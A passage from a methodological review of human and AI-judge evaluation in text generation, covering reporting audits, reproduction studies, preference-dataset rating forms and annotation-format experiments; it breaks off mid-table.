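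Nine of the researchers then recorded 16 facts about each evaluation, such as the exact question, the number of points on the scale, and the name and definition of the quality that people rated. Separate ratings of grammar and usefulness in the same paper counted as two evaluations, and the 165 papers contained 478 evaluations in total.

Some of these facts were hard to code. In a test on ten other papers, agreement beyond chance (Krippendorff's alpha) among the nine coders was 0.39 for the type of rating scale and 0.12 for the quality being rated. Among the five coders who agreed most, it was 0.64 and 0.25. The group revised its guidelines once more before the final coding but did not test agreement again.

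Howcroft and colleagues blame the low agreement partly on the papers, which were often so unclear that coding one took 25 to 30 minutes. The low agreement makes their counts of what the papers measured less trustworthy than their counts of missing information and scale types.

### What twenty years of papers left out

| Missing from the paper | Evaluations (of 478) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the quality | 98 | 21% |
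| Definition of the quality | 279 | 58% |
| Question or prompt shown to raters | 311 | 65% |

Just over half of the papers defined none of the qualities they measured, though the figure in the article's conclusion is about two-thirds. In most cases, readers therefore can't check the question for the faults that survey researchers look for.

People rated texts one at a time in 207 of the evaluations and compared or ranked them in 72. Another 48 asked people whether they agreed with a statement about the text. This format did worse than direct questions in the European Social Survey experiments.

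The audited papers used 204 different names for the qualities they measured, which the auditors reduced to 71 by grouping names that seemed to mean the same thing. Using one name for several qualities may be a worse problem. "Fluency" had 15 meanings, "readability" 10 and "coherence" 8. Seven of the meanings of fluency were single qualities, such as grammaticality or resemblance to human writing, and the other eight were combinations, one of which appears twice in the published list. The coders agreed so poorly on these meanings that the exact counts are unreliable, but two papers that report fluency scores could still have measured different things.

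Fifty questions asked about two or more qualities at once, as in "how grammatical and readable is this text?" Survey researchers call such questions double-barrelled. If a text is grammatical but hard to follow, a rater who focuses on grammar may give it a 4 and one who focuses on readability may give it a 2. Howcroft and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Chris van der Lee and others, who advise measuring a complex quality with several questions.

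According to Howcroft and colleagues, van der Lee's review and a 2018 review by Jacopo Amidei, Paul Piwek and Alistair Willis had already found many of these problems. Papers often left out the number of raters or texts, and many lacked a proper statistical analysis. In 2019 the same three researchers reviewed how 135 text generation papers from the previous ten years used rating scales, and found several departures from good practice.

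*Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* (2021) examined how researchers evaluate programs that write things like poems and jokes. They typically used a five-point scale, and none reported testing their evaluation form beforehand, though some may have tried it on a few colleagues without mentioning it.

These audits describe practice before chatbots became popular. The largest one pools two very different decades, so its figures can't show whether practice had improved by 2019. *NLG Evaluation* (2026), a short history of the field, reports that in 2000 researchers tried many kinds of evaluation and had no accepted standard.

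### Rerunning published evaluations

An audit of papers can't show whether different raters would have given the same results. In the ReproHum project, many labs set out to test this by repeating published human evaluations from natural language processing (NLP), the field that includes text generation.

Most experiments could not be repeated. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023) reports that only 13% of the papers it examined were practical to rerun and had enough obtainable information to do so. Belz, Thomson and colleagues estimate in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* that 5% of human evaluations can be repeated from public information alone, and about 20% with the original researchers' help.

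The project then found flaws in all but one of the experiments it had selected, serious enough that simply rerunning the experiments was of doubtful value. It decided instead to standardize each experiment first, then have two labs run it. By 2024, when Craig Thomson, Ehud Reiter and Anya Belz published *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, the team had found flaws in every experiment. In some cases, raters had seen the wrong system's texts because of programming errors. Some researchers had excluded participants or answers without a rule set in advance, and some published figures did not match the data.

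The selected experiments were few and not a random sample. Researchers who keep their files and answer emails are probably more careful than average, so the typical experiment could be worse. But the labs examined these experiments far more closely than a reviewer would, and some of the flaws may not have affected the conclusions.

To measure how far a repeated result is from the original, the project uses a form of the coefficient of variation, which Belz, Maja Popović and Simon Mille proposed for this purpose in 2022. With only two results, a and b, it comes to almost exactly

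Difference = 100 × |a − b| / average of a and b

Scores on a scale that starts at 1 are first shifted to start at 0. Suppose a system averages 4.0 out of 5 in the original experiment and 3.6 in the rerun. After the shift, the scores are 3.0 and 2.6, and the measured difference is about 14. If the original averages were 2.0 and 1.6, the gap would still be 0.4 points, but the measured difference would be 50. The measure treats 1 on the scale as a true zero, which is as doubtful here as it was for magnitude estimation. It also does not reflect whether the same system won both times, so the labs have to check separately whether the original conclusions hold.

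Belz and colleagues found that when researchers managed to repeat a human evaluation, both the scores and the conclusions often didn't match the originals well. Some reruns went better. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) repeated a test of software that detects errors in machine translations, using the original data, interface and guidelines, and found that the main claims held up, with some discrepancies. The rerun covered only English to German because the team couldn't find suitable annotators for English to Chinese.

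Such discrepancies are hard to interpret. Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025), in a study of NLP researchers' views and experience of reproducibility, point out that results can differ because of the raters and texts used or because of poor experimental practice. A single rerun often can't distinguish these causes. A successful rerun also doesn't show that the rating form was good, since reliable ratings need not be valid.

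Problems in a human evaluation can affect research beyond the original paper. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, notes that researchers treat human ratings as the truth when they test automatic metrics and also train some metrics on them.

### AI judges and the 8% figure

The largest recent audit, *Order in the Evaluation Court* (2026), covers 14,171 papers from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. That is too many for the researchers to read themselves, so three language models answered yes/no questions about each paper, such as whether it used an AI judge. They took the majority answer and had a fourth model check it. The researchers then narrowed the sample to 3,334 papers on the 30 most common text generation tasks.

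The models' final answers matched human coding of 110 papers 95% of the time on whether a paper used AI judges and 90% of the time on whether it used human evaluation. Two human coders had initially agreed 89% and 92% of the time on the same questions, so the models did about as well as a second person. But if 5% of the answers about AI judges are wrong across the whole sample, about 150 papers are misclassified, compared with 679 counted as using an AI judge. Some of these errors will cancel out in the total.

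In 2025, 46% of the papers used AI judges and 43% used human evaluation. According to the audit's abstract, fewer than 8% of papers compare the two. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* cites this figure as a share of the studies that use an AI judge, but it is a share of all 3,334 papers, most of which did not use one. Among the papers that did, the share is almost five times as high.

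| Papers using an AI judge | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compared it with human ratings | 254 | 37% |
| Had human ratings but reported no comparison | 179 | 26% |
| Had no human ratings | 246 | 36% |

Most AI judges still went unchecked. In 76% of the papers in the second row, people and the AI judge rated at least one of the same qualities, so the researchers could probably have compared their ratings. Some of the other papers may have relied on a judge that someone else had already tested, which is reasonable if the task and the prompt are similar.

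It is unclear from these figures whether AI judges are replacing human evaluators. After adjusting for year, task and conference, papers with an AI judge were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation as papers without one. The researchers conclude that the rise of AI judges does not mean people are being replaced. But teams that evaluate their systems thoroughly may be more likely to use both, and we can't tell from this comparison what a team would have done if AI judges didn't exist. Papers from 2025 were also less likely to include human evaluation than papers from 2020 (a ratio of 0.86), though this result was barely significant.

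Where papers compared AI judges with people, agreement depended on what was being rated. In 70 hand-coded papers, the typical correlation was moderately high for overall quality but around 0.4 or lower for fluency and coherence. *Order in the Evaluation Court* takes this as evidence that AI judges are weak at assessing specific qualities. Unreliable human ratings may also be to blame for the low correlations, as unreliable marks may have been in the geography exercise.

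The audit also grouped qualities by name rather than by each paper's definition. Papers have used "fluency" to mean many things, so the audit's figure for fluency probably combines several qualities, and AI judges may be much better at rating some of these than others.

### Reporting is not the same as quality

Suppose one team tests the question "How helpful is this answer?" in interviews and then asks it on an evenly labelled five-point scale, but reports only that people rated helpfulness. A second team asks people whether they agree that an answer is "fluent and helpful", and prints the whole form in an appendix. The second paper would score higher in an audit of reporting, although the first team probably has better data.

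Even when auditors can see from a paper that a design choice was poor, they can't tell whether it changed the result. A double-barrelled question, for example, might have produced the same ranking of systems as two separate questions. Only a split-ballot experiment could show whether it did. Audits can help researchers choose which experiments to run, since a fault found in hundreds of papers is more important to test than one found in three.

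Audits can also examine the forms when researchers publish them. *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines* (2024) looks for flaws in the instructions that raters receive. It can only cover instructions that someone has made available, and Howcroft and colleagues found that papers almost never included the instructions their raters received.

### Datasheets, checklists and whether people use them

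Howcroft and colleagues recommend that papers at least name and define each quality, describe the scale, and print the question with all its answer options. They also want the full instructions in an appendix. *Disentangling the properties of human evaluation methods* (Belz, Mille and Howcroft, 2020) adds a system for classifying evaluations, so that readers can tell which ones are comparable. The system would treat being grammatical and being pleasant to read as different qualities, even if two papers call both of them fluency.

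Anastasia Shimorina and Belz combined these ideas in the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a long form that researchers fill in for each experiment. It covers the systems, the sample of texts, the raters, the design, the ethics and, for each quality rated, the definition, the question and the scale. The labs that repeat experiments for ReproHum complete it, so it is workable for people who have agreed to use it. No audit appears to have counted how many other researchers use it. Researchers continue to propose other formats, including *EvalCards* (2025), a framework for standardized evaluation reports. This suggests that no single format is generally accepted.

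The evidence for compulsory forms is stronger. In 2023 Ian Magnusson, Noah Smith and Jesse Dodge analysed 10,405 responses to a reproducibility checklist that NLP conferences had introduced in 2020. Researchers reported more details, such as model settings and summary statistics, after its introduction. The checklist mainly covered computer experiments, but a similar requirement might work for human evaluation.

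Reiter (2024) argues in *Common flaws in NLP evaluation experiments* that the underlying problem is a research culture that puts too little emphasis on careful experiments. He would start by changing how journals review papers. Greater care addresses errors that a datasheet can't catch, such as loading the wrong texts, because a team that didn't notice the mistake would fill in the form as if it had loaded the right ones. Thomson, Reiter and Belz also recommend pilots, better testing of code, and registering the plan in advance.

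Better evaluations also cost more. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* acknowledges the cost but describes a detailed procedure that caught kinds of error the automatic metrics had missed. For AI judges, *Order in the Evaluation Court* proposes a cheaper check. If a public test set covers the quality being judged, researchers can report how well their AI judge does on that set. Otherwise, they should have people rate a subset of the texts. They should rely mainly on experts for qualities that AI judges are bad at rating.

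Authors now complete a checklist for the main NLP conferences, and those who used annotators state whether they reported the full instructions and how they recruited and paid people. The checklist has no item on whether anyone first tested the questions put to annotators.

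## Rating formats in published preference datasets

Some developers have published the forms or instructions that their annotators used, so anyone can compare them with the survey evidence. OpenAI describes its form for InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Anthropic describes an early form in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), and Meta describes one in *Llama 2* (2023). *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) explains how annotators rated answers for NVIDIA. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), a project led from Oxford, used a slider.

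| | InstructGPT | Anthropic | Llama 2 | HelpSteer | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 7, then a ranking of 4–9 answers | 8, from A to B | Choice of two, then 4 degrees | 5, for each of five qualities | 100, on a slider |
| Words | At the ends | Letters A and B | At every degree | For every level, in the guidelines | At the ends |
| Middle or way out | Midpoint, ties, skip button | Middle buttons for near-ties | "Negligibly better / unsure" | Midpoint | "N/A" on detailed questions only |
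| Yes/no items | 11 | None described | None, but a safety label for each pair | None described | None described |
| Instructions | Definitions of helpful, truthful and harmless | Examples, but largely annotators' own idea of "helpful" | Separate for helpfulness and safety | Criteria and examples | None on what makes an answer good |
| Testing | Revised when confusing | None described | None described | Test of annotators | Pilot with friends, family and colleagues |
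| Stated reason | Ranking is faster | None for the buttons | More varied requests | Less work than comparing every pair | Subjectivity, strength of preference, conversion to rankings |

"None described" doesn't mean that none existed. Anthropic's researchers may have tried several rows of buttons before settling on eight.

### InstructGPT's form

The overall rating runs from 1 ("worst") to 7 ("best"), and the points in between have no labels. Experiments support seven points about as well as five. They also give some reason to label every point when a developer pools ratings from many people, which is relevant here because OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. The missing labels probably did little harm, because OpenAI trained its reward model on the rankings rather than the ratings.

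OpenAI's annotators ranked between four and nine answers to the same request. Ranking four answers produces 6 comparisons and ranking nine produces 36, so OpenAI considered this faster than collecting comparisons one at a time. But an annotator who misreads one of nine answers can get eight comparisons wrong. OpenAI also found that the reward model overfit when the comparisons were shuffled together as separate examples, so it kept all the comparisons from each ranking together in training. Annotators rated each answer right before ranking them, so some may have just sorted the answers by rating.

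OpenAI encouraged ties between answers of similar quality, which fits the modest evidence in favour of midpoints. It also provided a skip button, which Eckman and colleagues note is unusual in labelling. However, the button skips the whole task, so an annotator who can judge everything except whether medical advice is harmful has to guess on that item or leave the others unrated.

The yes/no items are direct questions about the answer, but some are badly worded. One is "Encourages or fails to discourage violence/abuse/terrorism/self-harm", which combines two kinds of behaviour with four subjects. Taken literally, it applies to any answer that doesn't discourage these things, even one on an unrelated topic such as cooking. Annotators presumably ignored that reading, but they could easily have disagreed about whether the item applies to a crime story. Three items also have definitions that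 annotators must open or hover over, which survey respondents rarely do.

OpenAI originally asked annotators whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but this required too much speculation about how someone would use the answer. It replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer contains violent content. Cognitive interviews could have revealed this problem before the project began.

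A separate set of instructions, for rating the toxicity of a model's sentence continuations, gives inconsistent ranges for its continuity scale, a mistake that one interview might have caught. The introduction tells annotators to rate toxicity and continuity from 0 to 2, but the continuity scale runs from 1 ("not at all plausible") to 7. A later example then gives two plausible continuations a score of 2. Someone probably lengthened the scale without updating the rest of the text. The middle level of the toxicity scale also conflates slightly toxic text with text that only some people would find toxic.

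Annotators were also instructed to put helpfulness first when they judged answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The two sets of rankings therefore measure different things, even though annotators used the same kind of form for both.

### PRISM's slider

PRISM's 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, chose their own topics and often discussed religion, abortion or politics. At the start of each conversation, a participant saw answers from up to four models and rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to the participant.

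Kirk and colleagues wanted to encourage subjective answers and record how strongly people preferred one response to another. They also point out that ratings can be converted to rankings, but not the reverse. These are good reasons to collect ratings, but they don't justify using 100 points, since a seven-point scale also records strength of preference. The researchers acknowledge that their scale takes more mental effort than choosing a response and makes different people's scores harder to compare.

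Two of the project's decisions fit the survey evidence well. Hiding the number should discourage rounding, and the scores are spread smoothly except for spikes at 1, 50 and 100. The project also required participants to use a laptop or desktop computer, which avoided the problems sliders cause on phones.

Kirk and colleagues attribute the spike at 50 to participants who didn't move the slider's handle, which started there. The average score was 65, with a standard deviation of 29, so an untouched handle counts as a rating about half a standard deviation below average. All 68,371 scores are present because the software recorded a number whether or not the participant chose one. A line with no handle would have avoided recording scores that participants didn't choose.

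The overall rating had no "cannot tell" option. After each conversation, participants also rated seven qualities of their preferred answer, such as how well written it was, and could choose "N/A" for any of them. They chose it for at least one quality in more than a fifth of conversations. "N/A" meant that a quality was irrelevant, not that the participant didn't know, but people were clearly willing to skip a rating when they had the option.

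Before the conversations, participants also rated how far they agreed with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". This statement is double-barrelled, since an answer can be factual without being informative. Average agreement was between 86 and 89 out of 100 for factuality, fluency and helpfulness. The agree/disagree format may have raised these figures through acquiescence, but agreement that a model should reflect the participant's values averaged only 54, so participants were not agreeing with everything.

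The conversation also continued with whichever model the participant rated highest. Kirk and colleagues suspect that some participants may have rated an offensive model highly because it was more fun to argue with. A similar problem in surveys is motivated misreporting, in which respondents learn to answer "no" because "yes" leads to more questions. In hindsight, Kirk and colleagues think it might have been better to have participants rank the answers, either instead of rating them or as well.

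### Ties, uncertainty and degrees of preference

Lambert describes Anthropic's scale as having eight points and no tie option. The instructions told annotators to click near the middle if two answers were equally helpful or unhelpful. The researchers then discarded comparisons at the weakest level and counted all the others as equal wins. The two middle points therefore served as a tie option, and the other six recorded only which answer won. This threshold was lower than the one described in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of what developers disclose about their data, which infers that the better answer had to be considerably better to count.

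Llama 2's annotators first chose an answer and then said whether it was "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The last option groups responses from annotators who found the answers about equal with those from annotators who couldn't judge them, much as survey midpoints do.

The other degrees seem to carry information. On new comparisons, Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotator in 81% of "significantly better" cases, 68% of "better" cases and 61% of "slightly better" cases. Agreement in the lowest category was 55%, only a little above chance. We would expect agreement this low whether the answers were nearly equal or the annotators were guessing.

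Meta also used the degrees in training. It subtracted a margin m, larger for stronger preferences, from the difference between the two scores:

Loss = log(1 + e^−[r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m])

If the preferred answer scores 1 point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so the margin makes training push the scores further apart. An annotator who calls every small improvement "significant" would therefore distort this reward model, but not one trained only on which answer was preferred.

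For the safety comparisons, annotators also recorded whether each answer was safe. Both answers were unsafe in 35% of the pairs, both were safe in 47%, and only the preferred one was safe in 18%. Meta excluded pairs in which only the rejected answer was safe. The extra label takes a few more clicks, but it adds an absolute judgment of safety, whereas a comparison alone shows a winner even when both answers are unsafe.

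Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, lets users compare two models' answers and has offered a tie option. Because the site mainly ranks models, the tie option matters if it takes votes unevenly from the two sides. Survey researchers have found that similar options draw evenly from both sides in only some experiments.

### How much to define

Anthropic mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" meant, hoping that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for less checking. Its annotators agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices between two answers. OpenAI's annotators agreed with one another 73% of the time. The gap doesn't show that defining terms such as "helpful" improves agreement, because OpenAI had screened its annotators partly for agreement and Anthropic found that more sophisticated conversations were harder to judge.

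In longer instructions on a separate page, Anthropic asked annotators to check facts, but the researchers didn't expect much checking. Annotators often preferred answers with links that didn't work. Most of the data came from workers paid per task, which gave them a reason to hurry. Annotators also had no way to indicate that they hadn't checked a claim.

HelpSteer's guidelines define every level from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. About 200 annotators took a training course that ended with a test of 35 answers. The test shows whether annotators apply the guidelines as intended, but the guidelines themselves also need testing. If a definition has two reasonable readings, the test may exclude annotators who chose the unintended reading when the developer should have rewritten the definition.

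*ORBIT* (2026), which uses the data to steer models' behaviour, points out that the verbosity rating describes an answer rather than measuring its quality. A 4 means the answer is long-winded. Annotators therefore have to remember that a high score is good for some qualities but not for this one, which is easier if the form shows words beside the numbers.

Separate ratings are useful only if annotators can distinguish the qualities they are rating. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), a later version with the same scales, correctness correlated at 0.94 with helpfulness, up from 0.85 in the earlier version. Annotators may judge helpfulness mostly by correctness, or their general opinion of an answer may influence both ratings. The shared format can't fully explain the correlation, because verbosity used the same scale and correlated at only 0.06 with helpfulness. Coherence averaged 3.63 out of 4, so most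 answers were near the top of the scale.

### Yes/no rubric items

A developer can also replace the overall rating with a rubric of yes/no items written for one request. Suppose a user asks how to store and reheat cooked rice. The items might be whether the answer says to refrigerate the rice quickly, whether it says to reheat it until steaming, and whether it warns against reheating it twice. If x_i is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and w_i is the weight of item i, the score is

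Score = Σw_i x_i / Σw_i

With weights of 3, 2 and 1, an answer that meets only the first two criteria scores 5/6, or 0.83. Annotators don't have to weigh the criteria against each other, because whoever chose the weights has already done so. They also don't have to decide for themselves what a 4 out of 5 means. But an unreadable answer could still meet all three criteria and get a full score.

InstructGPT's 11 items were an early version of this format, but they were the same for every request. Most of the faults they covered were too rare for OpenAI to find statistically significant differences between models. An annotator who clicked "no" on every item without reading would usually have been right. Items written for a particular request should get more varied answers, which would make careless clicking easier to detect.

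Survey research supports parts of this approach. Eckman and colleagues report that separate yes/no questions produce better data than a select-all-that-apply list because people consider each item, though the format can encourage acquiescence. The height experiment described earlier suggests that several yes/no questions can replace a longer scale, but its questions all measured one thing, and the items in a rubric may not. The attorneys' rubric scores for legal answers showed that dividing a judgment into items doesn't always improve it.

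### Twenty-five opinions on each answer

Reward-model datasets usually have only one or a few judgments per item. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 people judge each item. Their 31,250 annotations cover answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and include both ratings of single answers and choices between two answers. The researchers wanted to study differences in taste, which requires judgments of the same item from more than one person.

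Even a sample of 25 people gives only a rough picture of a divided population, because a split of 15 to 10 could easily arise by chance if opinion were evenly divided. Researchers could ask the same people again, or ask how strongly they felt, to find out whether they were indifferent or had firm but opposite tastes.

Jiang and colleagues found that reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well when annotators disagreed about answers of similar overall quality. We would expect some of this drop from any predictor, because the average ratings of such answers differ very little. Ratings from additional annotators are still valuable because they show which answers have no agreed rating for a model to predict.

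NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, also from 2025, instead kept only the judgments that agreed most. That makes sense if the aim is one clean label per pair, but it removes some of the disagreement that Jiang and colleagues set out to study.

### Which survey lessons developers followed

| Lesson | Practice in these datasets | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Use about five to seven points | InstructGPT and HelpSteer did, PRISM used 100 | Probably reached independently |
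| Label every point | Llama 2 did, HelpSteer did in its guidelines, InstructGPT and PRISM did not | Applied in part |
| Offer a midpoint or tie | InstructGPT and Arena did, Anthropic and Llama 2 used their weakest category instead | Reached independently |
| Offer "cannot tell" | A skip button in InstructGPT, "unsure" mixed with near-ties in Llama 2 | Mostly ignored |
| Avoid agree/disagree questions | All the main judgments were direct, but PRISM's opening survey was not | Probably reached independently |
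| Test questions before use | Some piloting and revision, but no published cognitive interviews | Mostly ignored |

A rating form that follows survey advice is weak evidence that its designers knew the research, because five- and seven-point scales are conventional and "Which answer is better?" is an obvious question to ask. PRISM is the clearest case of deliberate borrowing. Kirk and colleagues cite work on visual analogue scales and say their design combines social science's methods of asking and observing.

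The most serious omission is probably a "cannot tell" option, because its absence affects the answers whose errors are hardest to notice. One alternative is to ask annotators only what they can check. OpenAI reported on invented facts in tasks where the answer was supposed to use only the information in the request, so annotators could look for anything the request didn't contain. This doesn't help with open questions about law or medicine.

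### Practical reasons for departing from survey advice

Training a reward model mainly requires knowing which of two answers is better, so some survey advice matters less here. Budgets also affect the choice of format. Meta chose pairwise comparisons mainly to collect a wider variety of prompts, though it said other formats were worth considering.

OpenAI chose ranking and NVIDIA chose separate ratings, and both justified their choice as less work than judging every pair. Rating four answers takes four judgments instead of six, and rating ten takes ten instead of 45. The saving is smaller in practice because raters don't have to judge every pair, as schools that use comparative judgment have found. NVIDIA later added comparisons to its ratings.

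Developers also want judgments of their newest model's answers. Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches because its reward model became less accurate as the language model changed. Lambert says that a typical contract with a data company lasts six weeks, that the first weeks are for calibration, and that buyers discard more of the early data. Weeks of testing would be hard to fit into that schedule, but a developer could test the rating form before the contract starts, because its questions can stay the same while the model's answers change. Ten interviews would cost very little compared with the roughly $500,000 that Lambert gives for a small contract.

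Some developers may already do this. Lambert says that buyers and data companies agree on intricate instructions, but that as of 2026 no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The forms in these papers are mostly from 2022 to 2024, and today's leading developers may use better or worse ones that they haven't published.

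## Experiments that change the format for annotators and AI judges

Most survey experiments asked people about themselves, so they can't show how much harm developers do by ignoring survey advice. A few researchers have run split-ballot experiments on annotators, and others have varied the format for AI judges. Most of these experiments used tweets or single sentences, and only a few used model answers.

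### One screen or two

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 American crowd workers to five versions of a form for labelling tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. The definitions were the same in every version. The researchers used each version to collect three labels for each of 3,000 tweets, then trained BERT, a small language model, on each set of labels.

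The last two columns of the table give the trained models' balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it. The test labels came from all five versions.

| Version of the form | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
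| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

Annotators who saw both questions on one screen used both labels least often. Some may have ticked one box and moved on, as satisficing respondents do with select-all-that-apply questions. Seeing the two categories together may also have made people exaggerate the difference between them. Kern and colleagues could not separate these explanations, partly because hate speech always came first on the one-screen form.

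The one-screen labels produced the worst model for offensive language. Models did no better when trained and tested on labels from the same version, so a mismatch doesn't explain this result. For hate speech, the one-screen model came fourth of five on balanced accuracy but slightly ahead on a measure that doesn't depend on a cut-off. Kern and colleagues do not name a best version.

In an earlier experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues (2022), which Kern and colleagues summarize, annotators labelled 40.0% of tweets offensive when the questions were on one screen, but only 34% to 35% when they were split across two. In the 2023 experiment, splitting the questions raised the rate instead. Eckman and colleagues cite that experiment as a clear case of a survey finding that carries over to labelling, but the 2022 figures make this less certain.

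In both experiments, annotators found more hate speech when they were asked about it first. The difference was 7.3 percentage points in 2022 (46.6% against 39.3%) and 1.4 points in 2023. Kern and colleagues report the smaller difference as highly significant. However, with about 9,000 labels per version, it is only about two standard errors even when all labels are treated as independent, and labels from the same annotator are not independent.

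### Order, fatigue and "don't know"

In the last two versions of the 2023 form, annotators went through their tweets twice, considering one label each time. They gave the second label less often than other annotators who considered it first. Kern and colleagues suspect fatigue. Eckman and colleagues report that Beck and others (2024) also found that annotators were less likely to flag tweets that appeared later, though that experiment could not show whether the annotators had grown tired or changed their standards.

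The preceding texts may also affect a rating. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports no experiment of its own on this, but one of its annotators noticed that they tended to give lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective texts in a row. One person's recollection is weak evidence, though the paper cites similar contrast effects in ratings of emotion, product reviews and hate speech.

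Showing each annotator the texts in a different random order turns these effects mostly into noise. Randomizing the order is harder when a developer collects judgments in weekly batches, as Meta did for Llama 2. Annotators then always see the newest model's answers last, so a drift in their standards could look like a change in the model.

An extra step before the rating can also shift the ratings. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 people completed a step meant to draw on their lived experience, and 44 did not. The first group rated the same 30 items as more harmful on average (3.12 against 2.78), and their ratings of each item varied more (an entropy of 2.05 bits against 1.88). Part of the difference in entropy is an artefact, because each item had about 20 ratings in the first group and 15 in the second, and entropy tends to rise with the number of ratings. The rest could be real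 differences of view that the step brought to mind, or just more noise.

Beck and colleagues' 2022 experiment also offered "don't know" to half the labellers. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the distribution of labels did not change. This is mild evidence that annotators won't use such an option to avoid work. The labellers were judging whether tweets were offensive, which most people can do, so the option may still be useful for harder tasks, such as checking an answer about Portuguese inheritance law.

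### Ratings that contradict comparisons

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared two ways of judging model answers: ratings and pairwise comparisons. Thirteen crowd workers rated answers from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared the same answers in pairs, with "equal" as an option. Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined the judgments of three. They also gave GPT-3.5 both tasks. When one answer in a pair had a higher rating, they counted it as the winner by ratings.

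| Ratings and comparisons | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same result | 41% | 42% |
| Gave a tie in one format only | 45% | 49% |
| Gave opposite winners | 14% | 9% |

Bansal and colleagues report that the two formats disagree in about 60% of cases. Most of these disagreements involve a tie in only one format, which is a much milder conflict than when the formats produce opposite winners. GPT-3.5's comparisons include many ties because the researchers recorded a tie whenever the model's choice changed with the order of the answers.

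The format may not be the main cause of even the remaining conflicts. Bansal and colleagues measured agreement among people who all made comparisons, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. One person agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time. By the same rule, ratings and comparisons agree about 63% of the time, and randomly matched answers would agree about 56%. Changing the format therefore did not clearly cause more disagreement than changing the person. The format could still have some effect that these figures don't show, since a combined judgment from three people should be more stable than one person's.

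In a further test, people saw both answers side by side and rated each from 1 to 7. The winners conflicted with those from the separate ratings in 58% of cases, although the scale was the same. Either seeing the answers together changes what people look for, or crowd workers' ratings of such answers are unreliable. Repeating the separate ratings with new people would have helped distinguish these explanations.

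The paper is also inconsistent about what people look for. According to its abstract, raters scored dense answers higher, while people comparing answers preferred accuracy. In its later example, people comparing the answers preferred the denser one, while raters penalized it.

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model picked the best of 64 candidate answers to each of 553 new requests, and people judged the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model.

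| How people judged the answers | Gain in win rate, reward model trained on ratings | Gain in win rate, reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| By rating | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

Training on comparisons looked much better only when people also used comparisons to test the results. A developer who uses the same format for training and testing could therefore overestimate that format's advantage. The evidence is suggestive at best, because with 553 requests the gap between 5.3 and 11.2 is about two standard errors.

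### Forcing one answer where several are defensible

Sometimes an annotator thinks that both "yes" and "no" are reasonable answers to a question such as "Is this response toxic?" Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show how forcing her to choose can make a good AI judge look bad. They write the distribution of recorded answers, O, as

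O = F(Eθ)

Here θ gives the share of raters who hold each considered view ("only yes", "only no" or "either"). E describes errors from inattention, and F describes how raters pick one answer when they accept both.

Suppose 30% of people think only "yes" is right, 30% think only "no" is right, and 40% accept either. If people in the last group pick "yes" a quarter of the time, 40% of the recorded answers are "yes", and the majority label is "no". Now suppose an AI judge has the same 30/30/40 split over many runs, but picks "yes" three-quarters of the time when it accepts either answer. It answers "yes" 60% of the time, so it appears to disagree with people, but the only difference is how often it picks "yes" when it accepts both answers.

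Guerdan and colleagues used five commercial models to judge toxicity in a dataset of online comments. The judge that looked best by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for this problem. Existing datasets usually record only forced choices, so an analyst has to make assumptions about how people chose. One assumption is that everyone who accepts both answers picks between them in the same way, which is doubtful if some people tend to say yes.

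New forms can avoid the problem by letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable, or by adding a "maybe" option for people who accept both answers. The "maybe" option seems safer for human annotators, because people doing a select-all-that-apply task may stop after marking the first reasonable answer.

### Which numeric range suits AI judges

Li and colleagues tested whether AI judges agree with people more on some numeric ranges than on others. Twelve students and six models each rated the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The students used the three scales in random order. The table shows the intraclass correlation between the students' and models' average ratings, and the reliability of the ratings from the six men and the six women.

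| Range | Agreement, all items | Agreement, summaries | Agreement, open-ended answers | Reliability, men | Reliability, women |
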